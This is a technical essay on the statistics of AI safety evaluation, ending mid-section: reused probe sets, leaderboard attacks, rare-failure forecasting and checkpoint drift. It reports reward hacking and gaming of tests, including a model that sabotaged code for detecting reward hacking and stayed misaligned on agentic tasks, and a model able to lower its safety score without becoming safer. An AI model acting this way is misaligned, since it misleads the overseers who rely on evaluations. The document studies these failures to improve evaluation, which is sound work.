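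Round 1 contributes one model to the list. Round 2 contributes two, one for each verdict on the first model, and round t contributes 2^(t−1). Over 40 rounds the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^39 = 2^40 − 1, or about 1.1 trillion. If they share the 5% equally, the bound for a clean run is

U = 1 − (0.05/(2^40 − 1))^(1/1000) ≈ 3.0%

The developer will build only 40 of these models, but the evaluator can't know in advance which 40, so her guarantee has to cover all of them. Much of the increase from 0.67% is unavoidable, since the developer who merged changes actually reached 1.4%.

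Suppose the search ends at the first clean run. Round 17 then takes place only if all 16 earlier checkpoints failed, so only one history leads to it. With one possible model per round, the list has 40 members and the bound is again 0.67%. This holds however the developer uses the failing verdicts.

Most searches fall between these extremes, with a few passes among many failures, so the evaluator can give larger shares of the 5% to histories with few passes. Suppose she gives each round 1/40 of the total and, within each round, gives histories with p earlier passes a combined 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) of that round's share. If three of the first 39 checkpoints passed, there are 9,139 ways to place those three passes, and the bound for a clean checkpoint 40 is about 1.9%.

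More informative feedback allows many more histories. In this table, all possible models get equal shares.

| What the developer learns | Possible models, roughly | Bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 40 | 0.67% |
| Pass or fail, for 40 rounds | 10^12 | 3.0% |
| The number of failures, for 40 rounds | 10^117 | 24% |
| Which of the hidden prompts failed, once | 10^301 | 50% |
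| The text of a single 1,000-token prompt, once | 10^5,000 | 99.999% |

If the developer sees the failed prompts and trains on them, no useful bound of this kind remains. For example, a checkpoint with a 1% failure rate fails on ten prompts, and the developer adds a filter that refuses exactly those ten. The patched model then passes every prompt on the list, but its failure rate is still about 1%. Fine-tuning on the ten prompts might also fix many similar ones, but rerunning the same list wouldn't show whether it had.

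The evaluator can still bound the new checkpoint's failure rate if the developer never sees the other 990 prompts. They remain a random sample of the inputs that the old checkpoint handled safely, so if the new checkpoint handles them all safely too, she can bound how often it fails where the old one succeeded. If she splits the 5% error probability equally between the two bounds, the old failure rate is at most 1.83% and new failures add at most 0.37 points, for a total of 2.2%. This is worse than the 1.7% she could have stated for the old checkpoint alone, because the calculation assumes that the repair fixed nothing.

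Splitting the list at the start is often better. The developer gets 500 prompts to use in any way, and the evaluator hides the other 500 until the developer has chosen one final checkpoint. If that checkpoint has no failures on the hidden half, the bound is 0.6%, far below 3.0%. But if the developer resumes work after hearing the result, the counting starts again.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

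*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that rations feedback from a holdout set. The analyst works freely with a training set but can't see the holdout. When the analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a model is, the algorithm computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers roughly agree, it returns the one from the training set, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

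The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that swapping any one example in the holdout barely changes the probabilities of the answers. The analyst therefore can't learn much about any particular example or tailor a model to it. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of "bad" hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout lets the method handle about four times as many.

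*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine learning competitions in which teams submit many models against the same hidden data and see their scores on a leaderboard. Its algorithm publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Other submissions leave the leaderboard unchanged, so teams learn little from them. Blum and Hardt required the leaderboard to be accurate only about the best submission so far. An earlier proof that accurate estimates are hard to give under adaptive reuse does not apply to this weaker goal.

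A contestant can get around part of this protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the error it tolerates. Halving the error takes about eight times as many examples. Safety teams in one company that get separate verdicts and share them are in much the same position as a contestant with several accounts.

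### Certifying each improvement

Sun and colleagues use the counting of histories in a method called REUSE. In each round, a language model proposes K changes to the current system. REUSE tests every candidate against the current system on the same fixed tasks, then tells the language model only which candidate it promoted, if any, and not the scores.

To compare two systems, REUSE looks only at tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. If the candidate is no better than the current system, each of these tasks is at best a fair coin toss for it. REUSE promotes a candidate only if its wins would be sufficiently unlikely under fair tosses. How unlikely depends on the history. With an overall error allowance α, a candidate in round t after p earlier promotions gets the share

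α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds, and K^p is the number of ways to choose the winning candidates in those promotions. Another factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The remaining factors are shrinking shares, like those used for an endless list of checkpoints, and keep the total at or below α. So with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

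Suppose α is 5%, K is 8, and half of each share goes to this test and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. In the first round, a candidate that never loses to the current system needs 11 wins. In round 200, after three promotions, such a candidate needs 58. Sun and colleagues also prove that some growth of this kind is necessary for a broad class of threshold-based rules. If the thresholds stay too low by a fixed factor, a proposer who sees only promotion decisions can eventually cause a false promotion with probability 1.

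The researchers tried the method on Covertype, a public dataset, where the task is to tell one type of forest cover from six others. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a classification program for 200 rounds, and they repeated this 30 times for each rule. They counted a promotion as false if the new system did no better than the old one on 50,000 examples that no rule had used. These are the results for some of the rules with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

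| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True improvement, points | Overstatement on the reused set, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite (population search, no correction) | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Best of K, no correction | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| 5% error per test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

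The share of false promotions was 20.7% under Elite, the worst rule, and 0% under REUSE. The rule that divides the 5% allowance equally also made no false promotions, even though it corrects only for the number of tests and ignores the dependence on earlier results. The experiment is good evidence against promoting changes without any correction, but it doesn't show that adaptive dependence did any harm. REUSE's clearest practical advantage over equal division was finding much more improvement. One likely reason is that REUSE uses more of its allowance early, when large improvements are easiest to find, whereas equal division requires 15 wins without a loss in every round.

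The false promotions also did little damage. Promoting the best of K produced as much true improvement as REUSE, and the reused set overstated that improvement by less than half a point.

Half a percentage point matters more in a safety test, where the claim may be that the failure rate is below 0.3%. REUSE would also have trouble with models that are already quite safe. If the current checkpoint fails on only five of the 1,000 prompts, no candidate can win more than five comparisons, so REUSE can't promote any. Sun and colleagues tested only classification accuracy, but mention safety metrics as a possible extension.

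### Strategies that fit in a few words

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use the same counting idea to ask why adaptive reuse is so often harmless. They gave AI research agents, all running on a Claude Opus model, eight machine learning tasks ranging from census data to language modelling. In one experiment, an agent could submit many models but learned only whether each one beat the agent's best so far. On all eight tasks, these agents did as well on held-out data as agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better.

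One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so with at most 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can come about in at most C(49, 6), or about 14 million, ways. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the margin of error is ±2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and ±4.7 for the seventh. A sharper formula for classification tasks reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

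In the other main experiment, the agents did see exact scores. A second agent then summarised each successful strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens, and a third agent tried to reproduce the result from only that prompt and the training data. For 38 of 41 improvements, the third agent came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it. In a language-modelling example, a 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce the result, but an eight-token prompt was not. If such a short prompt and the training data are enough to reproduce a model's performance, that performance can't depend on many details of the validation examples.

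This is weak as a formal guarantee. For 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula from Bertran and colleagues gives a margin of about ±20 points with 5,000 examples, and the guarantee covers only the reproduced model. They call the bound loose because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely.

They also checked that the method detects overfitting. They gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to make memorising more rewarding. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Attempts to reproduce these 38 from 128-token prompts all fell short, as did attempts for six of the other 64. The method therefore caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged about 9% of the rest.

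These were blatant cases, in which agents often trained directly on validation examples, so the test may be worse at detecting milder ones. It would also miss an agent that had memorised validation data during its original training, because the agent could then use that data without any feedback. Bertran and colleagues argue that this probably didn't happen, but say only datasets newer than the model would address this possibility more directly.

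### Several scores at once

Many safety reports give separate results for each kind of harm. This makes a probe set harder to reuse, because the developer learns something about the hidden prompts each time a new model takes the lead. If there is only one score, a new model changes the leaderboard only when it beats the record. Several scores allow more leaders, since one model can be best on weapons, another on self-harm, and a third on an even mix of the two.

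*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) calculates how much test data this requires in the worst case. A developer submits k models one after another, and users may weight the criteria however they like. The evaluator only has to estimate the best score so far under the requested weighting. The necessary test size grows like log k for any fixed number of criteria, but like √k once the number of criteria reaches a large enough multiple of log k. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, but the test sizes can't be compared directly because the constants in front of both are unknown. The √k growth remains even if the evaluator names only an approximate winner and gives no scores.

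They then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attack takes two existing models with different strengths and creates thousands of "routers", each with a random rule for choosing which model answers each question. None of these routers is actually a better model. The attacker keeps the rules that did well according to the feedback and builds a final router that follows their majority vote on each question.

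In one version of the attack, the benchmark revealed a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. In the other, it revealed only the overall score, and only when it set a new record. On average across the four benchmarks, the final router came first on the reused questions in 95.2% of trials with scores by task and 48.5% of trials with overall scores, but it never came first on held-out questions. The attacker submitted 32,768 routers on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, far more than the 40 models in the running example.

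Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, so a developer who saw a result for every combination would have 112 scores to respond to. The theorem concerns the worst possible developer, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary model development.

### Correcting the winner's score

An evaluator who doesn't need a guarantee for every round might only want a fair estimate of how well the final winner will do. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a method for developers who search for the best prompt or program to use with a model. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates. SIREN repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, uses one part to weight the candidates, and scores the weighted mix on the other. It then averages the scores over the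 splits and computes a confidence interval that also accounts for uncertainty in the weights.

SIREN was tested with 11 models on maths and law questions. Taking the highest score on the shortlist gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference on average, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. But the reference was the performance of SIREN's own weighted mix of candidates, which has nearly equal weights. A candidate that scores five points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight. Much of the gap therefore comes from comparing the best candidate with something close to the average candidate.

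Xu and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with how the rule it was meant to describe performed on fresh data. The average errors were 0.22 points for the plain winner and 0.24 for SIREN, so the winner's curse seems to have been small in these experiments. SIREN can't correct for a search that is still going on, because its guarantee requires a frozen shortlist and questions not used in the search, and a developer who trains on failed safety prompts has neither.

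### Why old benchmarks stayed informative

Researchers have used some machine learning benchmarks for years, with each new model building on what scored well before. In the worst case, this reuse could make the scores meaningless, but Bertran and colleagues describe two 2019 studies that found it had not. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but those that scored higher on the old test set mostly scored higher on the new one too. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where teams could see a public leaderboard while they worked and a separate test set decided the final ranking. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

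This evidence is mostly about which model is better, but a safety claim is usually about how often a model fails, and failure rates rose on the new image sets. Recht and colleagues didn't think overfitting was the main cause, but an evaluator who had promised the same accuracy on new images would still have been wrong.

One explanation for the good record, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to convincing improvements over the previous best, and so behave as if a Ladder were limiting their feedback. This fits safety prompts less well. Safety teams often read individual failures closely because one bad answer can matter more than the average, and each prompt they read reveals far more than a score would. Allouah and Duchi add that even a developer who responds only to clear improvements has less protection when there are many scores to improve.

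Another explanation is that most benchmarks have many possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that having more classes can limit how much an attacker gains from reusing a test set, because there are more ways to be wrong. A safety judge that labels responses only as harmless or harmful doesn't provide this protection.

Similarity between models also limits overfitting, but an evaluator can't count on it for safety prompts without measuring how much the models' failures overlap. Zrnic and Hardt suggested in 2019 that analysts' habits, such as paying most attention to recent results, keep them from exploiting a test set as thoroughly as an attacker would. A person who adjusts a training recipe may well have such habits. But if the failed prompts go straight into the training data, gradient descent fits the model to them regardless of the person's habits.

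The explanation from short descriptions seems the most useful for safety, because it distinguishes two kinds of repair. "Add refusals for requests about nerve agents, in all seven languages" is a short instruction that another team could follow without seeing the probe set. A collection of 300 failed jailbreaks with corrected answers is long, and a model trained on it may have learned little beyond those 300 cases. A developer could test this by giving a second team the original checkpoint and a two-sentence summary of the repair, but none of the prompts. If the second team's model fails on many prompts that the first team's model now passes, the first model probably passes largely because it was trained on them.

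## From a low failure rate to rare and worst-case inputs

Suppose an evaluator picks one checkpoint in advance, sees no failures on 1,000 random prompts, and reports a failure rate of at most 0.3%. If people then have 100 million conversations with that checkpoint, with inputs from the same distribution D, her bound still allows about 300,000 unsafe responses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to compare models, and notes that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures at high volume.

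To get the allowance down to one failure in 100 million conversations, she would need about 300 million clean responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which measures how often language models get school maths problems wrong, gives an upper limit of 5.3 failures in a million for models with no failures at an evaluation size of one million. At that limit, there could still be up to 530 failures in 100 million conversations. (The 5.3 figure matches a two-sided 99% interval. The one-sided 95% bound would be 3 in a million.)

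### How many prompts it takes to meet a rare input

Suppose one kind of input, say requests written in some obscure cipher, makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs from D, and the checkpoint fails on it every time. Each random prompt has a 99.999% chance of being something else, so the chance that 1,000 prompts all miss it is

0.99999^1000 ≈ 99%

If a failure occurs on 1 in 100,000 prompts, an evaluator needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This number comes from solving 0.99999^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99999).

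| Frequency of the input | Chance that 1,000 prompts all miss it | Prompts for a 95% chance of meeting it | Expected number in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 3 million | 100 |

Testing all 40 checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts doesn't help. The evaluator collects 40,000 responses, but if the prompts include no cipher request, none of the checkpoints gets one. If she used fresh prompts for each checkpoint, she would have a 33% chance of including at least one cipher request.

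Even a test that includes a cipher request may miss the failure. If the checkpoint fails on cipher requests only one time in ten, a random prompt leads to a visible failure once in a million trials, and she needs 3 million prompts with one response each.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked at how rare a harmful response to a single prompt can be. For each of 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak, they sampled 10,000 responses and collected one greedy (temperature 0) response for comparison.

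| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe with one response per request, but not with 10,000. However, an automatic judge labelled the responses, and its mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate is lower, at most about 1 in 50,000 on that model's responses, but the rate could differ for the other models.

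### Coverage on average and coverage at a given input

The 0.3% bound applies to an average over D, but a user with an unusual request may want to know about that request in particular. The same gap arises with prediction intervals. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, and wants the range to be right 95% of the time. *Marginal coverage* means that 95% of the ranges are right on average over all patients. *Conditional coverage* means that the range has a 95% chance of being right for a patient with a given set of characteristics. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the clinic's patients, the doctor could be wrong about every one of them and still have 95% marginal coverage.

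Some practical methods guarantee marginal coverage for any distribution of the data. But as Barber and colleagues explain, earlier work proved that a method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution only if its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero on its own.

Results on random prompts cannot usefully bound the unsafe probability at a sufficiently rare prompt if the bound must hold for every model. Suppose a procedure takes the results on 1,000 random prompts and returns an upper bound on the unsafe probability at one particular prompt x, correct with 95% confidence whatever the model. Compare a model that is never unsafe with one that always fails at x but behaves the same everywhere else. If x is so rare that the sample practically never contains it, both models produce the same data, and the procedure returns the same bounds.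 Only a bound of 100% is true for the second model, so the procedure has to return 100% at least 95% of the time, even for the model that never fails. An evaluator could do as well without any data by answering "100%" with probability 95% and "0%" otherwise.

This argument holds almost as strongly when the set of possible prompts is finite, because any given 1,000-token prompt is extremely unlikely to appear in a sample. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for conditional means, and the probability of an unsafe response to a given prompt is the conditional mean of a 0-or-1 label.

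Assuming that similar prompts have similar probabilities of an unsafe response would rule out the changed model. The covering arguments described earlier rely on this kind of assumption, but it is risky for language models. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to jailbreak the model, can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

A compromise is to bound the failure rate on every group of inputs above a certain size. The overall bound already provides a crude guarantee of this kind. If the overall failure rate is at most 0.3%, a group that makes up a share s of inputs has a failure rate of at most 0.3%/s.

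| Share of inputs in the group | Highest failure rate the overall bound allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.3% or less | 100% |

Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, no method can do much better than this crude route without assumptions about the data if the guarantee must hold for *every* group of the given size. Doing better becomes feasible when the groups are few and named in advance. For example, an evaluator who draws 1,000 prompts from each of 16 policy areas and sees no failures can bound the failure rate in each area at 0.58%, with 95% confidence that all 16 bounds hold.

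Between these extremes, the difficulty depends on how rich the collection of groups is, which Barber and colleagues measure by its VC dimension. For continuous inputs and a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, no method improves on the crude one once the collection shatters almost every set of 2n + 2 inputs, where n is the sample size. With 1,000 prompts, those sets contain 2,002 inputs, and the collection of all groups formed by splitting a 4,096-dimensional embedding space with a flat boundary already meets this condition.

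### Two models that a test cannot tell apart

The changed model above fails at a single prompt, which would matter little if hardly anyone sent it. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava considers a more worrying case, in which the inputs that cause failures are rare in testing but common in deployment. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

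Call the inputs that cause failures *triggers*. They make up at most a share ε of test prompts and at least a share δ of deployment inputs. There are two possible models, one safe and one unsafe, which behave identically on everything except triggers. On triggers, the unsafe model's average loss is higher by L, which is 1 if it always fails there and never fails elsewhere. The evaluator draws m random test prompts, sees only the responses, and has to estimate the failure rate in deployment. The proof compares the two models:

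1. On any prompt that isn't a trigger, both models draw their responses from the same distribution.
2. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the m test prompts is a trigger. The results then say nothing about which model produced them.
3. The two deployment failure rates differ by at least δL.
4. The evaluator has to name one number. If it lies below the midpoint between the two rates, it is off by at least δL/2 for the unsafe model. Otherwise it is off by at least δL/2 for the safe one. If a fair coin decided which model she got, and the results don't help, she is on the wrong side half the time, so her average error is at least δL/4.
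5. Allowing for the chance that some prompt is a trigger, her expected error for at least one of the two models is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test prompts and 10% of deployment inputs, with L = 1 and 1,000 test prompts. The lower bound on the evaluator's error is then 0.1/4 × 0.99, or about 2.5 percentage points. (A slightly sharper argument doubles it, because her errors for the two models always add up to at least the whole gap.) If none of the test prompts produces a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the test distribution, but the unsafe model fails in 10% of deployment conversations.

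In the second result, the evaluator can choose each prompt based on earlier responses and can use prompts from outside the test distribution. Srivastava uses the randomly scattered failures described earlier, so the chance that m prompts include a trigger is at most mε, and the lower bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound has ε where the first one has δ, so in the example it is 0.00025 percentage points instead of 2.5. Triggers are scattered randomly across test and deployment inputs alike, so they make up an average share of ε in both, and there is no large hidden risk for the test to miss. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could pass an adaptive test and then fail in 10% of conversations.

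The large error in the first result comes from testing on the wrong distribution. If the evaluator could sample real deployment inputs, 29 of them would give her a 95% chance of finding a trigger. The proof also assumes that the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one on all other inputs, even nearby prompts, and that the evaluator can't look inside the model. Srivastava built these models to be as hard to test as possible, and says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models are like this. The bounds do rule out a guarantee from black-box tests alone that would hold for every possible model.

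### Forecasting the worst prompts

Evaluators can do better if they make an assumption about unseen inputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the probability p that each prompt produces an unsafe response, because p = 1% is a warning sign that a pass-or-fail result would hide.

Their method estimates p for every prompt in a small evaluation set and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities. It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fits a straight line, and extends the line to rarer prompts. The justification comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the plot is straight for one of them, the Gumbel.

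A straight line means that −log p falls as a power of the number of prompts. In this invented example, −log p halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| The worst prompt in | Unsafe probability at that prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 32% |

An evaluator with 1,000 prompts and one response to each would almost certainly see no failures. But if she could measure the first two rows, she could forecast the rest. A probability of 1 in 100 million is too small for her to measure by sampling, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, directly from the model's token probabilities.

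The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For the specific sentence, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates can make developers think a model is safer than it is, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

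In a smaller test closer to real use, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for the keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. But 500 responses are too few to reliably measure a probability below 1 in 500, which leaves much less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

These are good results for a method that needs so few queries, but the larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, and both came from the same distribution. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100 million conversations is a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues think only slightly more extrapolation would be needed at real deployment scale. Nobody has checked that against ground truth, because it would take millions or billions of queries.

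Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, state two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail has to stay straight all the way to deployment scale, and the evaluation set has to contain the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. If the tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the sample is missing a dangerous kind of input, the forecast is too low. For example, 99% of 1,000-prompt samples contain none of the cipher requests, and the ten highest scores among ordinary prompts carry no information about them.

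Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user messages marked as toxic, with p as the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast underpredicted the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

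Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast is right. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. But this method trains the model against its own safety test, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model could lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its response. They checked 8,064 longer responses from each 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained one in none.

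*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that 1,000 prompts are too few for evaluators to check the shape of the tail from their own data. Zhou measured how heavy the tail of toxicity scores was, using a parameter that is 0 when the tail falls off exponentially and positive when it is heavier. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the parameter by 0.28, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not detect a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. By Zhou's formula, the top 5% of 1,000 scores determines the parameter only to within about ±0.28 when its true value is 0.

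Other methods assume a different tail. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models an attacker who keeps trying, and assumes that the chance of success per attempt follows a Beta distribution across harmful requests. The share of requests that survive N attempts then falls roughly as a power of N. Because a Beta distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, this model implies that enough attempts will succeed on every request, whereas fitting a straight line through the ten highest scores does not imply this about the typical request.

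### Searching for failures

Instead of extrapolating, one can look for the rare failures directly. Angell and colleagues do this for one prompt at a time with *importance sampling*. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more likely to answer harmful requests, then sample responses from this altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time, the harmful answers get an average weight of 1/5,000. Since they make up about half the samples, the estimate averages 1 in 10,000.

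With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. For 1,000 prompts, that reduces the number of responses from 10 million to between 500,000 and 1 million.

The altered model must be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this formally by mixing in some of the original model or switching back to it partway through a response. But if the altered model produces a kind of harm very rarely, that harm will still be missing from most samples, so the estimate will usually be too low.

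*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into stages. A probability of one in a million could be split into six stages of one in ten, each of which a few hundred samples can measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift computation towards partial responses that seem likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activations. Both methods depend on a score that rises before the failure happens, so they cannot guide the search towards a response that looks like an ordinary refusal until it suddenly turns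 harmful.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) combines search with extrapolation to estimate a fine-tuned model's rare-failure rate from amplified versions of the model. Its uncertainty bands widen as it extrapolates further, but they don't account for curvature, which can also make a Gumbel forecast badly wrong.

These methods help little if the dangerous prompt isn't on the list. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two alternatives in small transformers. One was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, and the other was extrapolation from a distribution fitted to the model's internal scores. Importance sampling did better, and both beat random sampling. However, Wu and Hilton could calculate how likely each input was because they had specified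 the input distribution exactly, and a developer has no such formula for what users will type.

Without one, a successful search shows that a failure exists but not how often it will occur. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can find prompts so strange that no user would send them, and can also miss real dangers because it searched the wrong kind of prompt or got stuck before reaching the worst one. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, particularly for an AI agent that can act on the world.

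## How much safety behaviour changes between checkpoints

Every bound so far covers only models that the evaluator has tested or can describe mathematically. In practice, people also assume that a checkpoint saved shortly after a tested one, or a retraining with a new random seed, will behave much the same. The moving failure region, an invented example, shows that neighbouring models with nearly equal failure rates can fail on completely different inputs. Evidence from real models is scattered, and most of it comes from research on other questions.

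### Reinforcement learning and preference training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. Models sometimes get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model might end a test program early so that the program reports success.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew it could hack. During training, they scored it on several tests of misaligned behaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. When the model learned to hack, its misalignment scores rose sharply on all of these tests, although the training tasks did not require any of this behaviour. When the researchers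 asked for help with code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well on chat-like tests, but the model remained misaligned on agentic tasks. An evaluator with a fixed list of chat questions would have concluded that the safety training had worked. The researchers chose hackable tasks and supplied the hacking methods, so the experiment shows that behaviour can change abruptly within a training run, but not how often this happens.

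Preference training gives a model pairs of responses to the same prompt and teaches it to favour the one labelled better. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared the open model OLMo 2 7B before and after this stage. Before it, the model almost never complied with harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused most plain harmful requests, but if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, it gave a harmful response 7.63% of the time. That figure is based on 100 responses to each of 120 prompts, judged by another language model. Some of the harmful responses were mild, such as an angry message to a passenger who hasn't paid for a lift.

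They also tested checkpoints saved during preference training and found that the behaviour emerged gradually, but they used only ten prompts. If one of them goes from always safe to always unsafe, the average failure rate rises by ten percentage points, so the result is weak evidence about how smoothly the failure rate rose across harmful requests in general.

A fixed probe set could easily miss the change in the main result. Suppose 10 of an evaluator's 1,000 prompts are harmful requests with a formatting instruction, and she collects one response to each. At a failure rate of 7.63%, she has a 45% chance of seeing no failures among them. She needs 38 such prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If none of her harmful requests has a formatting instruction, adding more like them will hardly help her detect the change.

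### Fine-tuning on harmless and harmful data

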